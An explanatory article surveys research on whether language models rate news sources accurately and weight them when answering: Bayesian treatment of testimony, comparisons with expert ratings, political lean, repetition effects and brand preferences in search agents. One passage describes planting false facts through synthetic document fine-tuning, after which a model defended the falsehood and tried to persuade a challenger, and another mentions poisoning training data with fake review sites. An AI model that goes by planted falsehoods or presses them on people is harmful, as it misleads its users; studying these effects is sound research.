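# Can language models judge how reliable a source is, and can they learn to weight their training data?

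## What does it mean for a language model to judge a source?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of documents that vary widely in quality, from encyclopedias and court records to advertising, rumour and deliberate falsehood. Many models also search the web while they answer, and the quality of what they find there varies just as much. A model that judged its sources well would rely more on those that are usually right. Source reliability here means how often what a source says is true, as far as anyone can measure that independently of the model.

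### Where a source can matter

Most of what a model can do comes from pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training. Software cuts the documents into tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each position in each document the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. The quantity it pushes down is the loss, which *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) writes as a plain sum. In words:

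loss = − Σ (over all documents) Σ (over all tokens in each) log p(token | the tokens before it)

A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to this sum, and one it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Every token has the same weight, so a sentence from a medical journal counts as much as an equally long one from a shop selling miracle cures, and no term in the formula depends on whether either is true. The text needs no labels, which makes it practical to train on corpora of 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴ tokens. It also means, as *Large Language Models* (2025) points out, that quality has to come from filtering and other preparation of the data.

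Repetition does count, because a claim that appears in a thousand documents enters the training loss a thousand times. *PretrainRL* (2026) describes pretraining as fitting the distribution of the corpus, and treats the uneven frequency of facts in the corpus as a main reason models state falsehoods. When documents contradict each other, training pushes the model toward predicting each one in its own context.

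*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) separates two roles that each token plays in training, as something to predict and as context for everything after it. A newspaper's name at the top of an article is context for every sentence below. If certain names tend to precede certain kinds of claims, a model can lower its loss by learning the association. So a model may well learn a good deal about what sources tend to say from an objective that doesn't include reliability, though whether the sources are right is a separate question.

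Developers follow pretraining with shorter stages. Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, often with the same next-token objective; *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) identifies the size and quality of the data as the key difference. The Allen Institute for AI has published the whole process for one family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering. The developers then trained the models to handle long documents, fine-tuned them on example answers, trained them on preferences between pairs of answers, and used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Some of those rewards are for answers that can be checked, as in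 mathematics and programming. This gives the model a signal for correctness, but only about its own answers, not about the documents used in pretraining.

The Olmo developers favoured better text in pretraining through a method they call quality-aware upsampling. They left the loss unchanged and included better documents in the mix more often. A document that occurs twice counts twice, so choosing how often to include it also sets its weight.

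A source can also matter in the prompt, the text a model receives when someone uses it. In retrieval, a system fetches documents, often from the web, and places them in the prompt with the user's question. This doesn't change the model's internal numbers, so the documents have no effect once they are removed from the prompt. Retrieval fills gaps in what the model learned, but it also creates knowledge conflicts, in which a fetched page disagrees with another page or with what the model learned in training. The model still has to answer, and a good answer would depend on who wrote the pages.

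### Three abilities that come apart

People who ask whether a model "knows" that a website is unreliable may mean any of three things. Rating a source means saying how reliable it is when asked. Weighing a source in context means changing an answer more or less depending on who made a claim in the prompt. Weighting data in training means letting some documents change the model more than others, either because developers arranged it or because the model has learned to do this.

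A model can rate sources well just by repeating their reputations, because its training data contains plenty of text about newspapers, journals and notorious hoax sites. To weigh sources, it must also use those reputations when answering a question about something else, such as the population of Angola, when nobody has asked about reliability.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, measured the gap between how models rate a source and how much it sways them. They asked models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named news site gave a different figure, and recorded how far the answers moved. In one version of the test, the models first rated the site. Those ratings had a rank correlation of 0.41 with a composite of published reliability scores, which is moderately good. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two orderings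 agree perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) The size of the movements had a correlation of 0.46 with the models' own ratings, so the models used their judgements only in part. The 0.46 probably makes the failure look somewhat worse than it is, because the size of a movement also depends on the question and on how far the claim is from the first answer, so even an ideal reasoner would score below 1. Even allowing for that, the ratings and the movements clearly differed, though none of the 13 models tested was newer than GPT-5.

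Weighting in training is further removed, partly because of timing. Early in pretraining, a model has no information about which sources are reliable, so it learns from all the text it is given. By the end, it may be able to identify a site as a hoax, but it has already trained on that site's pages at full weight. Conversely, if developers remove every bad source before training starts, they have weighted the data about as strongly as possible, but the model may be a poor judge of bad sources because it has seen hardly any. A good score on one of these abilities is therefore weak evidence about the other two, and experiments have to test each separately.

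### What "belief" means here

Saying that a model learned more from one source than from another is a claim about what it now believes, so "believes" needs a testable definition. Researchers in this area mostly use a functional one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares attributing beliefs to a model with taking the "intentional stance", which means treating a system as a rational agent in order to predict its behavior. Under the functional definition, a model believes a claim to the extent that its answers fit the claim across direct questions, indirect questions and challenges. This definition leaves open whether the model is conscious or has any inner conviction.

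In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) turned this into a set of tests. One of their false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the normal temperature is 350 °F. They asked the model for the temperature directly, and tested it indirectly by asking it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They challenged the claim by telling the model that someone had trained it on something false, or by having a second model argue against the claim over four turns. They also examined whether the false claim resembled true ones in the model's internal activity.

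They planted such facts in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, by several methods, two of which match the two places where a source can matter, the prompt and the training data. The first put the fact in the prompt, in the most convincing wording they could find. The second, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model on 40,000 generated documents per fact, all of which assumed the claim was true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. With both methods, the model answered indirect questions as if the false fact were true. When challenged, the prompted model often abandoned the fact, while the trained model usually kept defending it and sometimes tried to persuade its challenger. The exceptions were facts that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to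 criticise a text that stated it, so either test alone would have given the wrong picture of that model.

A false document in the prompt may make one answer wrong. But if a model has internalised the document, meaning that it treats the content as true when answering later questions, the error affects every answer that depends on that content.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model's responses are consistent enough to be called beliefs. They used three yes-or-no unknowns: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher result. For each case, they gave a model 16 different prompts, including requests for a probability, offers of a bet, and decisions with stated costs for each kind of error. They assumed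 that all 16 responses reflected a single hidden number between 0 and 1, estimated it from some of the responses, and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

The same study offers some support for the common shortcut of asking a model for a single probability. In the best models, that number had over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of responses, so an experimenter loses little by relying on it. The shortcut is riskier with weak models. Even a coherent belief can depend on context. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences in the reasoning the model wrote first. *Difficulties with Evaluating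 a Deception Detector for AIs* likewise warns that models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals. Coherent beliefs can also be inaccurate, since a model can make the same error 16 times.

### How far should a source move an answer?

People face the same problem, which philosophers have studied for centuries as the problem of testimony. Almost everything a person knows about history, science or distant places comes from what others have said. *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018) quotes David Hume's view that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony. Philosophers disagree about when such trust is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main positions. Reductionists require positive grounds for thinking a speaker reliable, such as a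 track record the hearer has checked. Non-reductionists allow a hearer to believe what people say unless there is reason to doubt it. Reductionists object that this would allow people to believe a random blogger, and non-reductionists reply that hardly anyone can check a track record without relying on more testimony. That reply applies especially to a model in pretraining, which can only check text against other text.

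*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) distinguishes two ways to assess what someone says. The first is to judge whether the speaker is honest and competent on the topic. Hearers can use the speaker's past accuracy as evidence, and even three-year-olds do so. The second is to check whether the content fits what the hearer already believes, regardless of who says it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, combines the plausibility of a claim with the reliability of its source. Suppose a question has four options, and a source names the right one with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong ones at random. The probability that the source names option A is r if A is correct and (1 − r)/3 if another option is correct. When the source names A, Bayes' rule takes the hearer's prior odds on A, which reflect how plausible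 the claim already was, and multiplies them by the ratio of these two probabilities, 3r/(1 − r), which reflects the source's reliability.

With r = 0.70, the factor is 2.1/0.3 = 7. A hearer with no idea of the answer gives A a prior of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 7 gives 7 to 3, which is a probability of 70%.

| Reliability r | Factor on the odds | Change in log-odds | A prior of 25% becomes | A prior of 50% becomes |
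|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1/3 | −1.10 | 10% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 3 | +1.10 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.70 | 7 | +1.95 | 70% | 87.5% |
| 0.95 | 57 | +4.04 | 95% | 98.3% |

At r = 0.25 the source does no better than a blind guess, so its answer should not change the probabilities. Below that, the option it names should lose probability. A source that is merely ignorant has a factor of 1, and to get below 1 it must be wrong more often than chance, as a liar would be. The log-odds column gives the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Researchers like this scale because a source of given reliability adds the same amount whatever the prior, so they can compare its effect across easy and hard questions. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) uses this benchmark, and the small models it tested depart from it, moving toward the named answer even when the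 prompt gives the source's accuracy as zero.

Even a reliable source may not overcome a strong prior. If the hearer initially gave A a probability of only 1%, a source with r = 0.95 that names A raises it to about 37%, still less likely than not. The same rule applies when two documents disagree. If one source with r = 0.70 names A, an independent one with r = 0.40 names B, and all four options start out equally likely, the factors are 7 and 2, and the probabilities should be about 64% for A, 18% for B and 9% for each of the others. Two sources with r = 0.70 that independently agree on A would bring it to 94%. If one merely copied the other, the probability stays at 70%, which matters because the web is full of copied text.

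Real cases are messier than this example. Errors cluster because people repeat the same popular mistakes, and a surprising claim is itself some evidence against its source, so r should not always stay fixed. The biggest problem is that nobody can look up r for a given website on a given question. Many experiments therefore test something weaker. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tests only whether confidence moves in the right direction. It should rise with supporting evidence, fall with contrary evidence, stay the same when the evidence is irrelevant, and rise more when the evidence comes from a reputable authority than from an anonymous post. Ashkinaze and colleagues test whether models put sources in the right order, using a measure called source discernment, which is the rank correlation between how far a model moves its answer and how reliable the claim's source is.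 A model could pass either test while trusting every source far too much, so passing shows less than agreement with the Bayesian figures would, though failing is hard to justify.

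## Can models say which sources are reliable?

Nobody can look up how often a given website is right, so researchers test models' ratings of sources by comparing them with professionals' ratings. Most of this work concerns news outlets, because several organisations have already rated thousands of them. Models agree with the professionals moderately well across the web and very well about famous outlets. It is less clear why they agree, and the reason matters most for sites with no reputation yet.

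### What the expert ratings measure

NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites, scores each site from 0 to 100 based on nine criteria, including whether it publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. A site that scores below 60 counts as unreliable, according to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*. Another service, Media Bias/Fact Check, grades sites' factual reporting on a 10-point scale.

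Such a score is only a stand-in for how often a source is right. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) stresses that NewsGuard scores measure a site's credibility under the company's rubric, not the accuracy of individual articles. A site that conceals its owner can lose points even if its stories are true, and a low-scoring site may reprint accurate stories from a news agency. *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models* (Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) also reports that evaluating a single outlet by hand takes months, which is one reason for wanting a model to do it.

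In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) measured how far the services agree by comparing six sets of expert ratings that used different criteria and scales. The rank correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. They then estimated the missing ratings statistically and combined the sets into a single rating for each of 11,520 sites, which captured about 68% of the variation in the ratings. The table gives some of their figures, rescaled so that 0 is the worst and 1 the best.

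| Site | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Panel of fact-checkers | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Before It's News | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The raters mostly agree on the highest- and lowest-rated sites but much less on those in the middle, such as Common Dreams, a progressive site whose scores range from 0.03 to 0.75. The share of sites that would fail a given cut-off also varies by rater. A cut-off of 0.60 would fail 80% of the sites that the fact-checkers rated but only 29% of those that Ad Fontes Media rated, partly because the fact-checkers rated a short list of mostly poor sites.

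### How closely models match the experts

The largest test of models against these ratings began in 2023 with one version of ChatGPT and grew to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, most of them released in 2024. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave each model the web addresses of 7,523 news sites, one at a time and with no other information. The model had to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if it had no knowledge of the site. They compared the models' ratings with the aggregate of expert ratings that Lin and colleagues had built.

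On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.50 with the experts' and 0.79 with one another's. Because the models agree with one another much more than with the experts, their agreement on a site is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent raters would be. The newer models did no better than the older GPT-3.5, which Yang and Menczer ran for comparison and which also reached 0.50.

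Within each company's range, larger models declined to rate a site more often than smaller ones, mainly when the site was unpopular. Yang and Menczer checked the answers for 200 sites by hand and found that models sometimes rated sites they had failed to identify, and sometimes mistook a site for a different organisation's. For example, five of the nine models treated aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, as the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Smaller models made more of these errors, so a large model's refusal is often better than a small model's rating.

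Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) found much closer agreement in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*. They had three openly available models rate the credibility of 27 American and 20 German outlets, with prompts in English and German. The models' ratings correlated with those of Media Bias/Fact Check at 0.80 to 0.84 for the American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for the German ones.

The rise from 0.50 to above 0.80 can't be read as two years of progress, because the studies used different outlets and different reference ratings. The 47 outlets were all prominent enough to appear in national opinion surveys, whereas the earlier list included many obscure sites. Prominence may not fully explain the rise, since Yang and Menczer found no clear link between a site's popularity and the accuracy of the ratings it did get. Media Bias/Fact Check publishes its ratings on the open web, where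 a model can learn them in pretraining, and Neves and colleagues found traces of this. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned one of the study's own rating sources in 1.8% of its explanations, and Llama 3.3 did so in 0.04%. These figures may understate how much the models learned from such sources, because a model can reproduce a rating without mentioning where it came from.

Correlations also don't show which mistakes the models make. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (*The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, 2025) gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable or unreliable. The models caught 85 to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse on the reliable outlets, of which GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The same two models rejected about three quarters of the outlets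 that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as medium credibility. A search tool that dropped every outlet these models called unreliable would remove most of the unreliable ones, but also many legitimate ones.

Tests of outlet ratings have used older models than those now in use, and even Neves and colleagues included none released in 2026. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) tests newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2), but it asks them to judge whether single articles are real or fake, which is a different skill from rating an outlet. It compares how often they mistake real articles for fake ones in entertainment and hard news.

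### Whose politics?

All these comparisons treat the experts' ratings as correct, but many people don't accept them. Critics object that the raters have their own politics, and survey data in Neves and colleagues show that agreement with the ratings differs by party. Trust in the 27 American outlets had a correlation with the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings of 0.72 among Democrats and 0.77 among Independents. Among Republicans it was −0.47, so they tended to trust the outlets that the experts rated higher less, although with so few outlets the correlation fell short of the study's threshold for statistical significance. The negative correlation could mean that the raters favour one side's press, as critics might argue, or that Republicans trust less accurate outlets, as defenders might.

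The services reply partly with assurances. NewsGuard says it is strictly nonpartisan and has investors and leaders from across the political spectrum. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, which pools many lists, admits only raters who have explicitly committed to non-partisanship. The agreement between rating sets is better evidence against bias. If six sets with different criteria rank sites in much the same order, one organisation's quirks can't explain the ranking. Lin and colleagues concede that averaging would not remove a bias common to all six, and raters who read one another's work are not fully independent.

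Yang and Menczer cite an earlier experiment by Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in which ordinary people's ratings of outlets differed with their ideology, but the combined ratings of both sides correlated strongly with the experts'. This makes it unlikely that the experts' ratings merely reflect one party's taste. The experts' ratings are probably good enough to distinguish Reuters from Infowars, but much weaker as a standard for judging whether a model is fair to a partisan outlet in the middle of the list.

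Models' reliability ratings tend to favor left-leaning sources more than expert ratings do. For 2,683 sites with a known partisan audience, Yang and Menczer subtracted the expert rating from the model's and compared the differences for left- and right-leaning sites. Seven of the nine models were more generous to left-leaning sites. This comparison measures only how far the models lean relative to the experts, so it would not detect a lean in the expert ratings themselves. Loru and colleagues also found that, among outlets NewsGuard considers reliable, models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than others. They suspect that the training data often pairs right-wing vocabulary with misinformation, which leads models to distrust legitimate conservative outlets that use similar words. Neves and colleagues suggest instead that models look left-leaning because they follow experts whose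 views are closer to those of the left. That may explain part of the pattern, but not a lean measured relative to the experts.

A single line in the prompt can change the ratings. When Yang and Menczer gave the models a Republican identity, all nine favoured right-leaning sites. With a Democratic identity, eight favoured left-leaning ones. With an Independent identity, five had no significant bias and four had a weak liberal one, and the ratings were slightly closer to the experts' than with no identity. An assistant that adapts to its user's politics might therefore tell different users to trust different newspapers.

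### Reputation or evidence?

A model that sees only a site's address can judge it only by the outlet's reputation. Yang and Menczer suggest that models from different companies agree so well because their training data overlaps. Loru and colleagues reran their test with the address in place of the homepage to see how much reading the site adds. Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both misses and false alarms, fell from 0.86 to 0.78, while GPT-4o mini's fell only from 0.79 to 0.77. Both models could therefore achieve most of their performance from the address alone. Reputation may have contributed to the higher scores too, because a homepage usually carries the outlet's name.

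In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) separated the effect of an outlet's name from that of the article's content more cleanly. They made screenshots of neutral news articles, changed only the newspaper's name at the top, and asked models that can read images whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source. In the model they studied most closely, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the log-odds of "yes" over "no" ranged from +6.32 for the New York Times (a probability of 99.8%) to −4.59 for the National Enquirer (1%), for the same articles. The model's ranking of the eight outlets correlated with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings at 0.88, though it misplaced some outlets, such as the Daily Mail, which it ranked too high.

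A further test used two versions of each story, one well sourced and one full of warning signs. The outlet's name counted about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing, and under a reputable name even the suspect version got a log-odds of +1.58, or about 83% for "yes". Some of this is reasonable, because the question was about the source, and one bad article should not make a model judge the New York Times unreliable. But if a page under a famous name reads like a hoax, the model should suspect that the name is false.

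When models apply explicit criteria, they choose somewhat different ones from ordinary readers. Loru and colleagues asked 50 Italian volunteers and a system of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash to pick five of six criteria, rank them, read a news site's homepage and up to two articles, and judge whether the site was reliable. Both nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. The model also consistently ranked transparency about ownership in its top three, as professional fact-checkers might, while the volunteers often put it last and gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. On 27 Italian outlets, the model identified every site that NewsGuard considers unreliable but also rejected many that NewsGuard considers reliable. The volunteers' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's.

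Loru and colleagues conclude that models probably rely on word associations where people reason about content, and they coin the term "epistemia" for the resulting illusion of knowledge. But their experiment records only which criteria a model ranks highly, not whether those criteria produced its verdict. The same doubt applies to the volunteers, whose supposedly deeper reasoning matched NewsGuard's ratings no better than chance.

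### Sites without a reputation

If ratings come mostly from reputation, they should be weakest for sites that nobody has written about. A new site has no reputation, and a small local paper may have so little that a large model declines to rate it and a small one guesses. Local outlets are also missing from the main comparison of homepages, since Loru and colleagues included only outlets with a national or international focus. A forger can exploit a newspaper's reputation by copying its name and logo, the same cues that affected the verdict in Liao and Cao's screenshots. Sites can also be confused without any forgery, as happened with aldf.com. Yang and Menczer warn that someone could also set up fake review sites that praise a bad outlet and wait for models to train on them.

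A model can instead judge a site by what it publishes. Pratelli and colleagues compared a language model with three experts on 352 Italian news articles. The model agreed well with the experts on three of six questions, including whether an article attacks a person or group, but its agreement was only fair on bias and sensational language. The researchers left out ownership, funding and editorial independence because an article's text usually gives no information about them.

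Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, rated whole sites with their names hidden. Llama 3.3 70B checked each article against web search results and looked for bias, propaganda and misleading headlines. A simple decision tree then graded each site's factual reporting by combining the fact-checking verdicts, giving full weight to articles from the latest year and half weight to those from the year before. Across 300 sites, these grades matched Media Bias/Fact Check's 95% of the time, compared with 85% for an older method that asks a model what it knows about the site. Most of the older method's errors were on the 30 sites that appeared after the models were released.

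This is the best evidence that a model can rate an unfamiliar site, but the method takes far more work than asking the model for a rating. The collection averaged 84 articles per site, and each article needed a search for evidence. If the search can't confirm an article's claims, the article may count as "mixed", which puts a local paper with a genuine exclusive at a disadvantage. A fraudulent site can also easily imitate good journalism by having a language model write in a neutral tone with accurate headlines. A long record of accurate reporting is harder to fake, but even an honest new site doesn't have one.

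## Do models give reliable sources more weight when they answer?

A model that can say which of two websites is more reliable may still give both the same weight when it uses them to answer a question. To test this, researchers ask a factual question, such as a person's date of birth or the number of pupils per teacher in Haiti, give the model a relevant claim attributed to a source, and measure how much its answer depends on that source. The results seem to conflict. In some experiments models rank sources clearly and consistently, but in the largest one a source's reliability made almost no difference.

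### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. To separate the effect of the source from the models' prior knowledge, they took 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities from an existing dataset and produced alternative descriptions that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters. This gave 7,440 pairs of equally plausible but contradictory descriptions. The sources were also fictional: government agencies and newspapers in made-up places, ordinary personal names, and social media handles such as @GrantedMortal7505.

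The model saw both descriptions as tables, followed by a multiple-choice question with the two conflicting values as options. The researchers recorded the probability of each option, first without sources and then with a source attached to each table. Their preference measure is the difference:

source preference = P(option A, with sources) − P(option A, without sources)

If a model gives option A a probability of 50% without sources, and 70% when a government agency supports A and a private person supports B, its preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any tendency the model already had to choose A. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because many models favour whichever option comes first.

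All 13 models gave more weight to a claim with a source than to one marked "No source available". Government agencies ranked highest, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both agencies and newspapers above both kinds of individual. Every model's preferences were also transitive, so a model that preferred agencies to newspapers and newspapers to people also preferred agencies to people. Among newspapers, models favoured those with a larger circulation, and among social media accounts, those with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

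When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", 11 models still produced the same ranking, so it was not just a result of forcing them to choose. Most of them rarely used the new option, although nothing in the prompt showed which description was right. OLMo-2 32B gave the option a probability of 0.2%, with or without sources.

The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference had the same direction as the preference in the models' answers but was significantly stronger. In another 38, it was significantly reversed. A model's ratings are therefore an imperfect guide to the weight it gives a source, even when the sources are invented and prior knowledge can't interfere.

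An invented agency has no track record, so this experiment can't show whether the models were right to prefer it. The order is a sensible default, since agencies and newspapers usually have some procedure for checking facts and a random account usually doesn't. But a model that always followed it would give more weight to a dishonest ministry than to an honest witness.

### The same source, twice

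The ranking no longer held when the weaker source's claim appeared more than once. Schuster and colleagues set a claim from one government agency against a claim from social media users, and varied how the users' claim appeared in the prompt. The table gives the average size of the change in preference from the same test without the extra user or copy.

| How the social media claim appeared | Users making it | Copies of the text | Change in preference |
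|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| Two users named above one shared table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |

All the models switched to the social media claim whenever the text appeared twice, but they still favored the agency when two users shared one table.

Bayes' rule gives a different pattern. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the agency gives one while a user gives the other. If the agency is right 90% of the time and the user 60% of the time, the agency's claim multiplies the odds on its answer by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the user's claim multiplies the odds on the other answer by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The agency's answer should then have odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%. A second, independent user who agreed with the first would reduce that to 80%, but a repeat of the first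 user's claim would leave it at 86% because it adds no evidence. The models did nearly the opposite, hardly reacting to another source and reacting strongly to another copy.

Repetition had this effect even when the repeated text had no source. Claims also seem more accurate to people after a single repetition, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The weakness is serious for a model that searches the web, because anyone can post the same text on several pages. A system could delete exact duplicates before the model sees them, but paraphrases are harder to catch. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped only partly. Further training worked better, but the researchers tried it on only one small model.

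### Preferences among real names

In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden preferences among real news outlets, academic journals and online shops. They gave each of 12 models two news stories with the same content in different words, put a different outlet's name on each, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. They balanced the order, so a model that kept choosing the same outlet's story must have been responding to the name. Larger models had stronger preferences, and the models with strong preferences largely agreed with one another.

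Some of these preferences depended sensibly on the topic. Models chose the version labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and medical science, but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. Other results are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the prompt used its full name, but in only 53% when it used its X handle, @apfactcheck. Some models also treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its age in years or its founding date.

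Khan and colleagues then used real articles from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning reports on the same event. For each of 3,855 events, a model had to choose one of three articles. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names without changing the articles, the choices shifted with the names, and models chose right-leaning articles more often when these carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. An apparent preference for a political viewpoint may therefore be partly a preference for certain outlets, which matters for bias audits. Asking the models not to favour any source made little difference.

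*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026) extended the question to agents that search the web themselves. It tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, which are newer than the models in most of this research. The agents handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers, each with specific requirements. The researchers compared results from different sites that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position. All 12 models preferred some sites and avoided others in all three areas.

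These preferences could outweigh the quality of the result. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of items where one met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one of them. Agents chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from an avoided site. They chose it 19% of the time when both sites were neutral, and 2% of the time when the worse item came from an avoided site and the better one from a preferred site. Some of this gap results from the method, because the study counted a site as preferred if agents often chose its items in the same set of searches. Items from preferred sites may also have advantages that the requirements don't cover.

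Swapping only the sources, while keeping each item's title and text the same, gives cleaner evidence. In shopping, GPT-5.6-Luna chose an item 27 percentage points more often when it was attributed to a preferred source than to an avoided one, and Gemini-3.7-Flash did so 38.5 points more often. For academic papers, the effect ranged from about 9 to 21 points across the 12 models.

Such a preference can begin as a reasonable shortcut. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the product that better met a request, using made-up shop names. If one shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70 to 75% of the time when two products were equally good. If the better products were split evenly between the shops in training, the models chose each shop about half the time. The models had learned to use the shop's name as a substitute for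 checking the product, although the training never rewarded them for preferring a shop in itself.

### A test against measured reliability

A model could strongly and consistently prefer famous outlets or familiar shops even if that preference had little to do with which sources are right. In July 2026, Ashkinaze and colleagues used a benchmark called Learn2Discern to test whether models respond to reliability itself. They compared a model's first numerical answer (the prior) with its answer after the prompt added a news site's figure (the posterior), and measured the distance between the two.

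The claimed figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. If Haiti had 40 pupils per teacher in some year, a site might give 13.3, 20, 40, 80 or 120. The 4,248 questions came from trivia and common-sense tests, real web searches, World Bank statistics and a long-running survey of American opinion. Many were obscure enough that a model was unlikely to have seen the exact question in training.

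The researchers chose 132 news sites, 22 for each combination of high or low reliability and high, medium or low popularity. They measured reliability with the combined expert ratings of Lin and colleagues. Popular sites in this set were no more likely to be reliable than obscure ones, so the researchers could separate the effects of reliability and popularity. They tested 13 models in nearly 670,000 trials altogether.

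Source discernment was between 0.02 and 0.06 for every model. Across all models, how far the answer moved had a correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. The table shows five of the models. Truth discernment is a similar correlation, but it replaces the site's reliability with how much closer the site's claim was to the truth than the model's first answer. The last column shows how often a model kept a correct first answer when the site gave a wrong one.

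| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Kept a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.019 | −0.01 | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |

In a simplified case where half the sites are reliable and each claim either moves the model's answer by a fixed amount or doesn't move it at all, a correlation of 0.03 would mean a difference of about 3 percentage points in how often claims move the answer. For example, 51.5% of claims from reliable sites would move it, compared with 48.5% of claims from unreliable ones.

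The correlation is also noisy, because the movements are in the units of each question. A small change in an answer about a country's population is a much bigger number than a complete change in an answer about how many legs an insect has. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore also compared sites within the same question and with the same multiple of the true answer. They calculated how often the more reliable site produced the larger movement, counting ties as half. Chance is 0.50, and every model scored 0.51 or 0.52. Frequent ties would also pull this score toward 0.50, but the result rules out the units as the whole explanation.

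The models rated the sites only moderately well (their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the experts') and only partly acted on those ratings (a correlation of 0.46 with how far they moved their answers). The second figure is less impressive because the prompt that asked for the ratings also told the models to move a lot for highly reliable sources and very little for unreliable ones. The models had also seen the claim before they rated the site, so an implausible figure could have reduced both the rating and the movement. Source discernment against the expert ratings was only 0.089 with this prompt, though that was better than without it.

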